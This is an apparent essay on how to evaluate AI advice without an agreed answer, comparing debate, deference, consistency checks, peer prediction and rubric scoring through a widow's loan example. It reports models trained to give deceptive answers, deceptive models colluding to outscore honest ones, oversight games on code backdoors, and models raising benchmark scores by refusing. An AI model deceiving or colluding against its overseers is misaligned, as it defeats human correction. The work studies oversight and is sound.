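A good debate about the loan could establish whether the widow can live on her pension, what the bank would take if the business failed, and how often businesses in this condition recover. The debaters may still disagree about how much the son's need should weigh against his mother's security.

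They could try to divide this question too, by asking how badly he needs the money, how anxious she would be without it, and whether he has helped her in the past. The answers are relevant, but somebody still has to decide how much each one matters, which is the same kind of question.

In the earlier example, lending would cost the widow £5,000 more on average than refusing, according to the raters' probabilities. Suppose a debate persuades both sides to accept those probabilities. The judge must still decide whether giving the son a last chance is worth £5,000. A judge who puts security first will say no, while one who puts the freedom to take risks first may say yes. Neither answer contains a false claim for the losing debater to expose, so the expected advantage of truth over falsehood doesn't help. Debaters who are trained to win will learn which weights their judges hold and argue from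 those. The verdict will be better informed than an ordinary rater's vote, but it will still depend on the same values.

One objection is that people sometimes change their values for good reasons. A debater might ask the judge whether she would stop a 78-year-old from spending £10,000 on a cruise. If she wouldn't, she may realise that she has been overprotective. The opponent could reply that a cruise company won't telephone every evening to ask for more. The judge may decide better for having heard these arguments. But if she changes her mind, an observer without an answer key can't tell whether she has corrected a mistake or given in to the more persuasive debater.

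### Why a method must do better than deference

The simplest way to use a capable AI is to accept whatever it says. This takes no effort and is as accurate as the AI. An evaluator who spends an hour on an elaborate method and ends up less accurate than the AI would have done better, on average, to defer to it.

Suppose the AI is right on a share *a* of yes/no questions. The evaluator keeps a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Her own accuracy is then

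a·k + (1 − a)·c.

This is higher than *a* only if she corrects more errors than she rejects right answers, that is, if (1 − a)·c is greater than a·(1 − k). Suppose she wrongly rejects one in twenty of the AI's right answers. To do better than deferring to the AI, she must correct more than 15 per cent of its errors if it is right 75 per cent of the time, and more than 95 per cent of them if it is right 95 per cent of the time.

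*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared two simple forms of help with this baseline. In the first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered each question alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and answered again. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions.

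Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, which was significantly below the AI's own 75 per cent. The AI gave each of the 192 participants one wrong answer, and 72 of them (about 38 per cent) still got that question right. The overall result implies that participants kept only about 82 per cent of the AI's right answers. Compared with accepting every AI answer, they gained 9 percentage points by correcting its errors and lost 13 by rejecting its right answers.

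Not all of the 72 corrections are evidence of good oversight. In 20 of them, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 others, people got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together useful information from its replies, or did both.

Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, as in a one-round debate. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the overall benefit was not statistically significant. The arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a developer who fears a few disastrous errors more than many small ones might accept a method that catches more of the disastrous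 ones without raising overall accuracy.

### Research that made people more confident in wrong answers

People in the first study had a median of about seven minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they recorded their confidence, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a simple form of decomposition, a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a disputed Lojban word.

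The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The quality of the list may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

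After doing their own research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An answer that reaches a false conclusion usually contains many true statements, and people may have become more confident in the conclusion each time they confirmed one. A rater checking the advice to the widow might likewise confirm the interest rate, the tax rule and the wording of the agreement, and become surer of a recommendation that doesn't follow from them.

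People did gain less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, so their research was of some use. But ten people who used only a search engine, without seeing the AI's answers, were right 73 per cent of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. The group was small and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random, so its results can't show that the AI's answers did harm, but they do suggest that an evaluator should form her own view before reading the AI's.

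That may be hard to arrange. Evaluators can often guess what a well-known AI would say, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the guess alone could bias them. In the widow's case, the rater usually sees the AI's advice before any critique or debate begins, because the rater's task is to evaluate it.

### An earlier success reconsidered

These results contrast with a well-known 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while talking to an AI. On tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension, people with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. This seemed to show that even a simple method could help a weaker evaluator get the right answer from a more knowledgeable but unreliable system.

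Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, wrong answers tended to follow longer conversations. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't.

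This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, even if the person has no skill at finding the AI's errors. If someone knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and the AI is right on 75 per cent of the others, together they will get 82 or 83 right. The benefit comes from the person knowing some things the AI doesn't, and it disappears once the AI knows them too.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more errors, and the reading test showed no such pattern. But the reanalysis does show that success against a weaker AI may not last. In the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues also caution that their negative results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested.

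### Weak AI judges and stronger models

Developers often use AI judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge assess a stronger model's work. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

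The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. Both sets have answer keys. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Stronger model | Weaker judge | Change in score with a critic |
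| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

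In the three successful pairs, the critic mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairs by arguing that critique helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of merely summarising it. This is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's opening statement, which suggests that a developer could often replace a full debate with a single independent critique.

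A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input. A critic of the advice to the widow can similarly point to any misstatement of the law for the judge to check. But if the critic says the advice gives too little weight to her security, the judge has nothing to check. Elasky and colleagues hope debate could turn a vague judgement into smaller objections that are easier to assess, but they say their experiments don't test this.

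*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how oversight changes as the difference in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. AI models played four games: debate, Mafia, one about backdoors hidden in code, and one called Wargames. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent who is eliminating them one by one. Higher general ability improved play in both roles, but it improved detection more than deception. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, oversight succeeded most often in debate at a given difference in ability, but it succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

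Debate's advantage may come partly from the questions used to test it. Recchia and colleagues note that stronger judges did better in the debate game, while stronger debaters made no difference. The game used factual and reading questions of constant difficulty, so the stronger judges may have already known the answers. More general knowledge would not give a judge the answer to the widow's question.

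### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An AI judge may also share the errors of the system it judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that models are less useful as overseers of one another when they are similar. Developers train models on much the same text and often with similar methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 20 of 100 cases. A judge that catches 80 per cent of errors of every kind misses 4. If the judge shares the mistaken belief behind 10 of the errors, it catches none of those and 8 of the other 10, so it misses 12. A developer who tested the judge only on the other 10 errors would still think it catches 80 per cent.

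Debate doesn't reliably expose a mistaken belief that both debaters share, because neither will dispute it. An AI that wrongly thinks a family loan takes priority over a bank's claim won't challenge an opponent who says so. A human judge might know better, but she may not think to ask about a point on which the debaters agree.

### Allowing for human errors that nobody can locate

In May 2025, Irving, now at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposed a way to deal with systematic human error. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He changes the rules of debate so that a winning argument has to hold even if up to that fraction of human answers are wrong.

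Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob first chooses a set of no more than a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of these, he may replace the human's answer with any other. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds up no matter which fraction ε of the human answers are wrong.

Suppose Alice argues for the loan, and her whole case depends on the judge agreeing that a son's livelihood outweighs some of his mother's security. Bob can win by overwriting that one answer. Alice does better if she can also argue that the loan protects the widow, who may hand over everything later if she refuses now. Bob must then use some of his allowance on the questions behind that argument too. The rule therefore favours conclusions that several separate arguments support.

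Bob's set may contain far too many questions to list. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, as each question comes up, whether Bob would reject the human's answer. Testing the copy on a sample of questions would show whether it rejects more than ε of them. Bob would have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. But experimenters can measure how often people are wrong only by comparing their answers with the right ones, and many of the questions people would have to answer in a debate have no answer key.

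Irving gave two replies. In some cases, a team of experts with plenty of time can answer more accurately than an ordinary judge, and comparing their answers gives some idea of ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what the method can tolerate rather than by what is safe.

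Comparison with experts works well for many factual questions. It works less well when standards differ, because people with more time and expertise may only apply their own standard more consistently. In the earlier example of two defensible standards, each human was right 95 per cent of the time by the security standard and 77 per cent by the freedom standard, so the same answers would give an ε of 5 per cent by one standard and 23 per cent by the other. An experimenter has to choose between the standards before measuring ε, and the debate was supposed to help with that choice.

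### A fraction of which questions?

Irving himself raises the further difficulty that the fraction ε could refer to the questions people ordinarily face or to those that trained debaters put to them, which may be very different. A person who is wrong about only 1 per cent of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the strange ones that a debater has learned to steer towards.

Each choice causes a problem in the loan debate. If Bob may overwrite the answers to 1 per cent of all ordinary questions, he can overwrite every answer about old people lending to their children, because these questions make up far less than 1 per cent. Alice could then never win by appealing to human judgement about such loans. A comment on Irving's post argues similarly that the questions relevant to any one computer program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could overwrite every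 answer that mattered.

If ε refers instead to the questions that come up in debates, Bob's allowance covers only a few of those about the loan, and Alice has a fair chance. Developers can see these questions by watching the trained debaters. But they would then be assuming that people are right about nearly all of them, including how to weigh a son's need against his mother's security. Irving accepts that the limit on human error remains an assumption whichever set of questions it refers to.

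### When people disagree about the facts

Debate has shown some promise on public controversies that do have an answer key. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as claims about how well different masks filter the air. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question either. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer.

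| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | One adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | One adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Debate's advantage was statistically significant for mainstream judges but not for sceptics. Debate was especially good at protecting correct beliefs. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser.

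The comparison favours debate, because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser was right and in about 37 per cent when it was wrong. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time, about 75 per cent of their verdicts would be correct, more than with debate. Recchia and colleagues likewise argue that experiments should compare debate with an AI that argues for the answer it actually favours. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had beaten that baseline with human judges and a modern leading model.

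Even so, people with opposed views became more accurate after hearing the same kind of debate, which is useful evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs about facts. It doesn't show that the widow's raters could converge on the right weights, because the mainstream judges and the sceptics disagreed about claims that experts could check. Rahman and colleagues needed the experts' answers to tell which changes of mind were improvements.

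### When people disagree about the values

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested AI models on questions without a consensus. They assembled ten datasets on subjects including moral dilemmas, cultural norms, political controversies and matters of taste. Where they had records of people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70 per cent of people had agreed. Some of the dilemmas came from the same kind of Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used, but the people judging these posts had split evenly.

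Five models answered the questions directly, judged between prepared arguments for each side, and took part in three-round debates that another copy of the same model judged. They could always choose a neutral answer or declare a tie.

The models were often neutral when they answered a question directly, but much less often when they judged a debate. On moral dilemmas, neutral verdicts were 30 to 67 percentage points less common than neutral direct answers for four of the models, and 3 points less common for the fifth. A model asked directly whether it is better to have many friends or a few close ones might say that it depends on the person, but pick a winner when it judges a debate on the same question.

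The choice of debaters made little difference to how often each judge declared a tie. GPT-4o did so in 33 to 40 per cent of debates, depending on which of the five models supplied the arguments, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8 to 11 per cent. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges tend to keep their initial stance. The rate of ties is only indirect evidence for this, since a judge could change many verdicts and still declare ties equally often.

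When a judge picks a winner, it may mean only that one side argued better, and a model could say that without contradiction while finding both answers defensible. But a developer who uses the verdict to score or train an AI will treat it as showing which answer is better. Radharapu and colleagues also accept that neutrality isn't always right, since some questions that divide people still call for a definite answer. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

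One side of a contested question may also have a more persuasive advocate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured. The judges were AI models too, and their prior beliefs affected the verdicts. If both debaters in the loan case lean towards security, the argument for the loan may lose because its advocate argued it less persuasively.

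Human judges are open to similar influences. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) that even on detective puzzles with known solutions, manipulative presentation moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. When there is an answer key, a developer can at least measure this effect and try to reduce it, but on a question about weights she can't tell how much of the verdict comes from presentation.

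### Getting the facts from a debate without a verdict on the weights

A developer can still learn a lot from a debate over the loan if she doesn't ask the judge to pick an overall winner. She can have the debaters state which facts, weights and applications of a principle each recommendation depends on, and ask the judge to rule only on claims that someone can check. If the AI wrongly said that the widow would be repaid before the bank, the debate can expose the error and the developer can count it against the AI. The same goes for an answer that contradicts itself or ignores something the widow said about her wishes.

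The debate can show what each side has to assume about the weights. The case for refusal, for example, assumes that the widow values a last chance for her son at less than £5,000. Most raters who simply voted for refusal would never have stated this assumption, but once the debate makes it explicit, the widow can say whether it is true of her.

The list of assumptions is only as complete as the debaters make it. If both AIs have learned to consider only lending and refusing, neither will suggest giving the son £5,000 as a gift, and the judge may never think of it. Debaters from different developers, or a person who has been through a similar family crisis, might bring it up. The developer would then have another option to compare and a better account of each option's drawbacks. If the developer still asked the judge to name the best option, the answer would depend on how much the judge valued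 an old woman's security.

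## What can be tested without an agreed right answer?

A consistency check tests whether an AI's answers to related questions contradict each other, so an evaluator can use one without knowing the right answers. If an AI gives the widow's son a 60 per cent chance of repaying the loan and, in a separate conversation, a 60 per cent chance of not repaying it, at least one of those figures is wrong. The evaluator needs no knowledge of his business to see this.

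### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes consistency checks for systems whose judgement is better than the tester's. The tester starts with a rule about how the true answers to related questions must fit together, then looks for questions on which the system breaks that rule. Each violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one.

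Their first test was on chess, which computers play far better than any human. The program Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it doesn't change who is winning. A beginner can therefore check whether Leela gives such a position and its rotated copy the same rating, even without knowing what the rating should be.

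Fluri and colleagues also had two language models forecast events decades ahead, and had one of them decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In the bail test, they changed only each suspect's criminal record, making it better or worse. The table counts chess ratings that differed by more than 0.25, and forecasts that scored above 0.2 on a 0-to-1 measure of inconsistency.

| System | Rule | How often the system broke it |
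| --- | --- | --- |
| Leela (chess) | Rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing | 0.6% |
| Leela | Playing the move Leela recommends changes nothing | 0.2% |
| Leela | Playing the only legal move changes nothing | 0.05% |
| Leela | Exchanging White's and Black's positions changes nothing | 0.01% |
| GPT-4 (forecasts) | The chances of "yes" and "no" add up to 100% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | Rewording the question changes nothing | 12.5% |
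| GPT-4 | Sports records and running totals never go backwards | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 | Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (bail) | A worse criminal record never turns a refusal into bail | 5% |

The figure for Bayes' rule looks worse partly because the threshold was stricter, since a gap of just over 4 percentage points was enough to count.

Leela's failures were rare, but some were severe. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold. Fluri and colleagues also used an algorithm to evolve positions that would make Leela as inconsistent as possible, and found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as with random sampling. A developer who tests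 an AI on randomly chosen cases may therefore miss most of its worst mistakes.

Leela still plays better than the people who found these errors. A failed check exposes a mistake, but it doesn't show that the system judges worse than its evaluators. To compare them, a developer would have to give the evaluators the same checks, and they might fail more often than the system.

The bail rule can be tested without an answer key because people who disagree about who should get bail can still agree that an extra felony is no reason to grant it. The low failure rate is only limited evidence of good judgement. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model had only a few facts about each suspect and could apply simple rules to them consistently, whether or not the rules were legally sound.

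### Does consistency predict accuracy?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measured whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They tested forecasters based on eight language models against ten rules of probability, one of which concerns conditional forecasts. If an AI gives the son's business a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and gives him a 60 per cent chance of repaying if it does, it must give a 30 per cent chance that the business survives and he repays.

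One of their measures of inconsistency is the profit a bettor could be certain of making from the AI. An AI that gives repayment and default a 60 per cent chance each should be willing to pay £60 for a ticket worth £100 if the son repays, and another £60 for a ticket worth £100 if he doesn't. It would spend £120 and get back £100 whatever he did. Their formula is more elaborate but relies on the same idea.

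They then compared inconsistency with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Inconsistency on the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 for questions from forecasting websites and at 0.71 for questions written from news articles. The rule that "yes" and "no" must add up to 100 per cent was much less useful. Inconsistency on that rule correlated with the score at 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. For all ten rules together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, or 0.85 and 0.66 on a second measure of inconsistency.

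This is partly because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The same models' error rates on a standard multiple-choice exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency was a somewhat better guide to accuracy than the exam, but Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and caution that later forecasters may not follow the pattern.

They also tried to improve a model's forecasts by making them more consistent with each other. Their program asked the model related questions and adjusted its forecasts to reduce the conflicts between them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

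More recent results on ordinary exam questions are weaker. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that a consistency-based score correlated with the correctness of individual answers at −0.02 to 0.15, depending on which model did the scoring. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, and their best AI judge reached only 0.24. Still, consistency seems to be a better guide to a forecaster's general quality than to whether a particular answer is correct.

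### Checking advice

A developer can use the same kinds of checks on practical judgement. She can reword the widow's message, making it curt in one version and rambling in another, and see whether the advice changes. She can add irrelevant details, such as that the business sells bicycles and that it rained all week. She can also swap the parties by having the son write, "Should my mother lend me her savings?" If the facts are the same, whether the loan is a good idea shouldn't depend on who asks, so this also tests for sycophancy.

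Rewording alone can have a large effect. Fluri and colleagues tested a small model that predicted whether a court would find a human rights violation. When they reworded the one fact the model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

Someone still has to decide which changes shouldn't matter. In chess the rules settle this, but in the widow's case the evaluator has to use her own judgement. If she considers the son's nightly telephone calls family chatter, she may add them as an irrelevant detail and then fail an AI that correctly recognises them as pressure. In the war crimes experiment, similarly, a formalist would call the defendant's likeability irrelevant and conclude that the federal judges had failed a consistency check, while a legal realist wouldn't accept the check. The most useful checks therefore rely on changes that every reasonable standard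 treats alike, as the bail test did.

### Arguing both sides

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested whether models keep the same position when users ask them to defend opposite ones. The researchers collected about 115,000 issues from Wikipedia passages about criticism and controversy, and had an AI write two requests about each. For example, one request asks the model why it believes sweatshops are a net harm to workers, and the other asks why it believes they are a beneficial part of economic development. A model with a settled view would accept one request and object to the other. Another AI rated how well the two answers agreed, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

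Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66, while GPT-4o scored 25 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest, at 69, but it refused 30 per cent of requests, and the scoring treats two refusals as perfect agreement. Sonnet 4 refused only 7 per cent but said it lacked information in response to another 24 per cent. A model can therefore raise its score by declining to take a position, which would be of little use to the widow.

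A low score may also have a cause other than unstable values. The model may treat "explain why you believe" as a request for the best case anyone could make, as a barrister would. Even then, a user who asks why she should lend will get a persuasive case for lending and may take it for advice. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a high score while holding values that many people consider undesirable.

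### Moral sensitivity under distraction

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant material changes what a model notices. They generated 1,000 short moral cases covering a wide range of concerns, set among friends and family, at work, in institutions and between social groups. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each case, then did so again after the researchers added an unrelated short story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else.

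The researchers compared the lists with software that represents each feature's meaning as a string of numbers and scores the similarity between two features, with 1 as the maximum. Depending on the model, lists from the clean and distracted versions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, while lists from unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. The distractions usually changed how many features a model listed, but Kilov and colleagues conclude that the content stayed largely the same. A much smaller model's scores fell to the level of unrelated cases under several distractions, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

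It could easily miss a subtler one. Suppose a model lists ten features of the widow's case, including that her son is pressuring her. After a distraction, it lists the other nine but omits the pressure. If those nine each have a similarity of 0.9 to the original, and the closest match for the pressure scores 0.6, the average is 0.87. That is higher than any of the eight models' averages, even though the omission could reverse the advice. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral shifts.

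A model may also identify the same features but weigh them differently. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues in which emotional distractions shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues took their short stories from that study but recorded only which features the models listed, not the models' judgements. The two results are therefore compatible, because a sad story could leave the list of considerations unchanged and still make a model more likely to tell the widow to help her son.

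### An adviser who is consistently bad

An adviser who tells everybody never to lend money to a relative would pass every check described above, because his answer doesn't change with the wording of the question, which side asks or what else the person mentions. But he would be wrong to give that advice to a millionaire whose daughter needs to borrow £500 for the tools to start work.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything passes several of their ten checks, including the ones on rewording and on "yes" and "no". Kilov and colleagues note that a model could appear perfectly stable by giving the same generic list for every case. Such checks are especially likely to miss a blind spot that follows a simple rule, because the AI makes the same mistake each time.

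Failing a check can be more informative than passing one. Suppose good advisers pass a check 90 per cent of the time and bad ones pass it 60 per cent of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that an adviser is good by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If a developer then trains bad advisers until they also pass 90 per cent of the time, neither result changes the odds.

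Improvement on one check may not extend to others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, the model's failure rate on the yes-and-no rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

A developer can catch the adviser who always says no by also checking that his answer changes when it should. Few people would give the millionaire the same advice as a widow with £60,000. But this only works for differences the developer already knows are important.

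### When an answer is surprisingly popular

Consistency checks compare a judge's answers with one another. In other methods, judges predict what other judges will say. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, can sometimes identify an informed minority this way. Each person answers a question and estimates how many others will give each answer. The rule then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people voted against it.

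Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but imagine that 65 people out of 100 say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. They expect 83 per cent of people to agree with them. The 35 who say no realise that this is a common mistake, so they expect 69 per cent to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

0.65 × 83 + 0.35 × 69 = 78 per cent.

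Only 65 per cent said yes. "No" got 35 per cent of the vote, more than the 22 per cent people had predicted, so the rule selects "no", which is the right answer, while a majority vote would have selected "yes".

This works because people know roughly how the vote would go in either case. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 95 per cent would say yes, and if it weren't, 65 per cent would. Nobody is certain which is true, so their predictions fall between those figures. The actual vote is at the bottom of the range, as one would expect if Philadelphia is not the capital. Unlike the estimate from three judges, which counts shared errors as skill, this method can correct an error most judges share, provided a minority knows better and the predictions reveal it.

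Suppose 100 raters vote on the widow's question. Thirty favour the loan because they have seen parents refuse at first and later hand over everything, and they expect 25 per cent of raters to choose it. The other 70 haven't thought of this danger and expect 10 per cent to choose it. The average prediction is 14.5 per cent, but the loan gets 30 per cent of the votes, so the rule correctly favours the raters who know more.

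But the same figures could arise even if no one knew more than the others. The 30 may simply give more weight to the widow's freedom, while the 70 put security first and underestimate how many people disagree with them. The rule would still choose the loan, but only because people underestimated its support. The rule also can't select an answer that no rater has thought of, such as a £5,000 gift to the son.

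### Peer prediction with a weak judge

Peer prediction scores a judge's answer by how much it helps somebody predict what other judges will say. Qiu and colleagues used it to evaluate language models with a much weaker model as the predictor. The weak model estimates how likely one AI is to give the answer it gave, first without any help and then after reading a second AI's answer. The second AI's score is

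log P(first AI's answer, given the second AI's answer) − log P(first AI's answer).

If reading the second answer raises the estimate from 10 to 30 per cent, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate to 5 per cent, the score is about −0.7. The weak model never has to decide which answer is right. The method assumes that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, whereas someone who gets it wrong can't predict a better-informed answer.

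Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores from a model about one sixtieth of its size. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. In another experiment, they asked weak models directly how good an answer was. These judgements were worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the other AI's answers. A misleading answer therefore does more damage to its predictions and gets a lower score.

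The results were uneven, though. A very small predictor scored the honest version of one model above the deceptive version on 79 per cent of questions, but a larger predictor did so on only 44 per cent.

The proof that honesty is rewarded assumes that all the models start with the same expectations about which answers will come up. Qiu and colleagues show that the result still approximately holds without this assumption if the group is large and varied enough, and its members and the predictors come from the same population. The proof doesn't cover models that collude. In one test with four participants, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group, though honest models sometimes still scored higher when the predictor was weaker.

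How well the scores matched accuracy varied greatly by subject. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior expectations differ more outside science. If so, the widow's case is a particularly poor fit. Honesty is also not enough, because several AIs that all sincerely believe old people should never lend to their children would predict one another very well.

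### Scoring the reasoning instead of the conclusion

Evaluators who disagree about what the widow should do may still agree on what a good adviser would consider. *MoReBench* (2025) applies this idea to 1,000 moral scenarios, for which people wrote more than 23,000 scoring criteria. Each criterion has a weight, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets it. For the widow, the criteria might include asking how much she needs to live on, considering what would happen if she refused and her son came back, and not urging her to sign anything that day. Two answers with opposite conclusions could both get full marks.

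Johnson and colleagues would go further and test how an adviser chooses between ways of thinking about a problem. They suggest starting with tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Published tasks may be in models' training data, so researchers should keep a task's structure but change its content. For example, the widow could become a retired teacher whose sister wants to borrow against her house. Most existing tests of whether AI systems understand their own limits compare their confidence with their accuracy. Johnson and colleagues consider this match between confidence and accuracy much easier to measure than wisdom, but too narrow, since it doesn't show whether an adviser knows when to seek another perspective or how to balance people's interests.

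They also propose having a model state its strategy as well as its answer, and rewarding it only if both are right. A developer could give the model one version of the widow's message that lists her income and debts and another that leaves them out. A good strategy for the first is to work out what she can afford, and for the second to ask her about her income and debts. Evaluators may be able to agree on these strategies even if they disagree about the loan. But a model may describe a strategy that it didn't use.

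### Who writes the criteria?

However, the people who write the criteria may have the same blind spots as the people who would otherwise have rated the answers. If none of them thinks of giving the son money instead of lending it, an AI that suggests this gets no credit and may lose marks for not discussing repayment.

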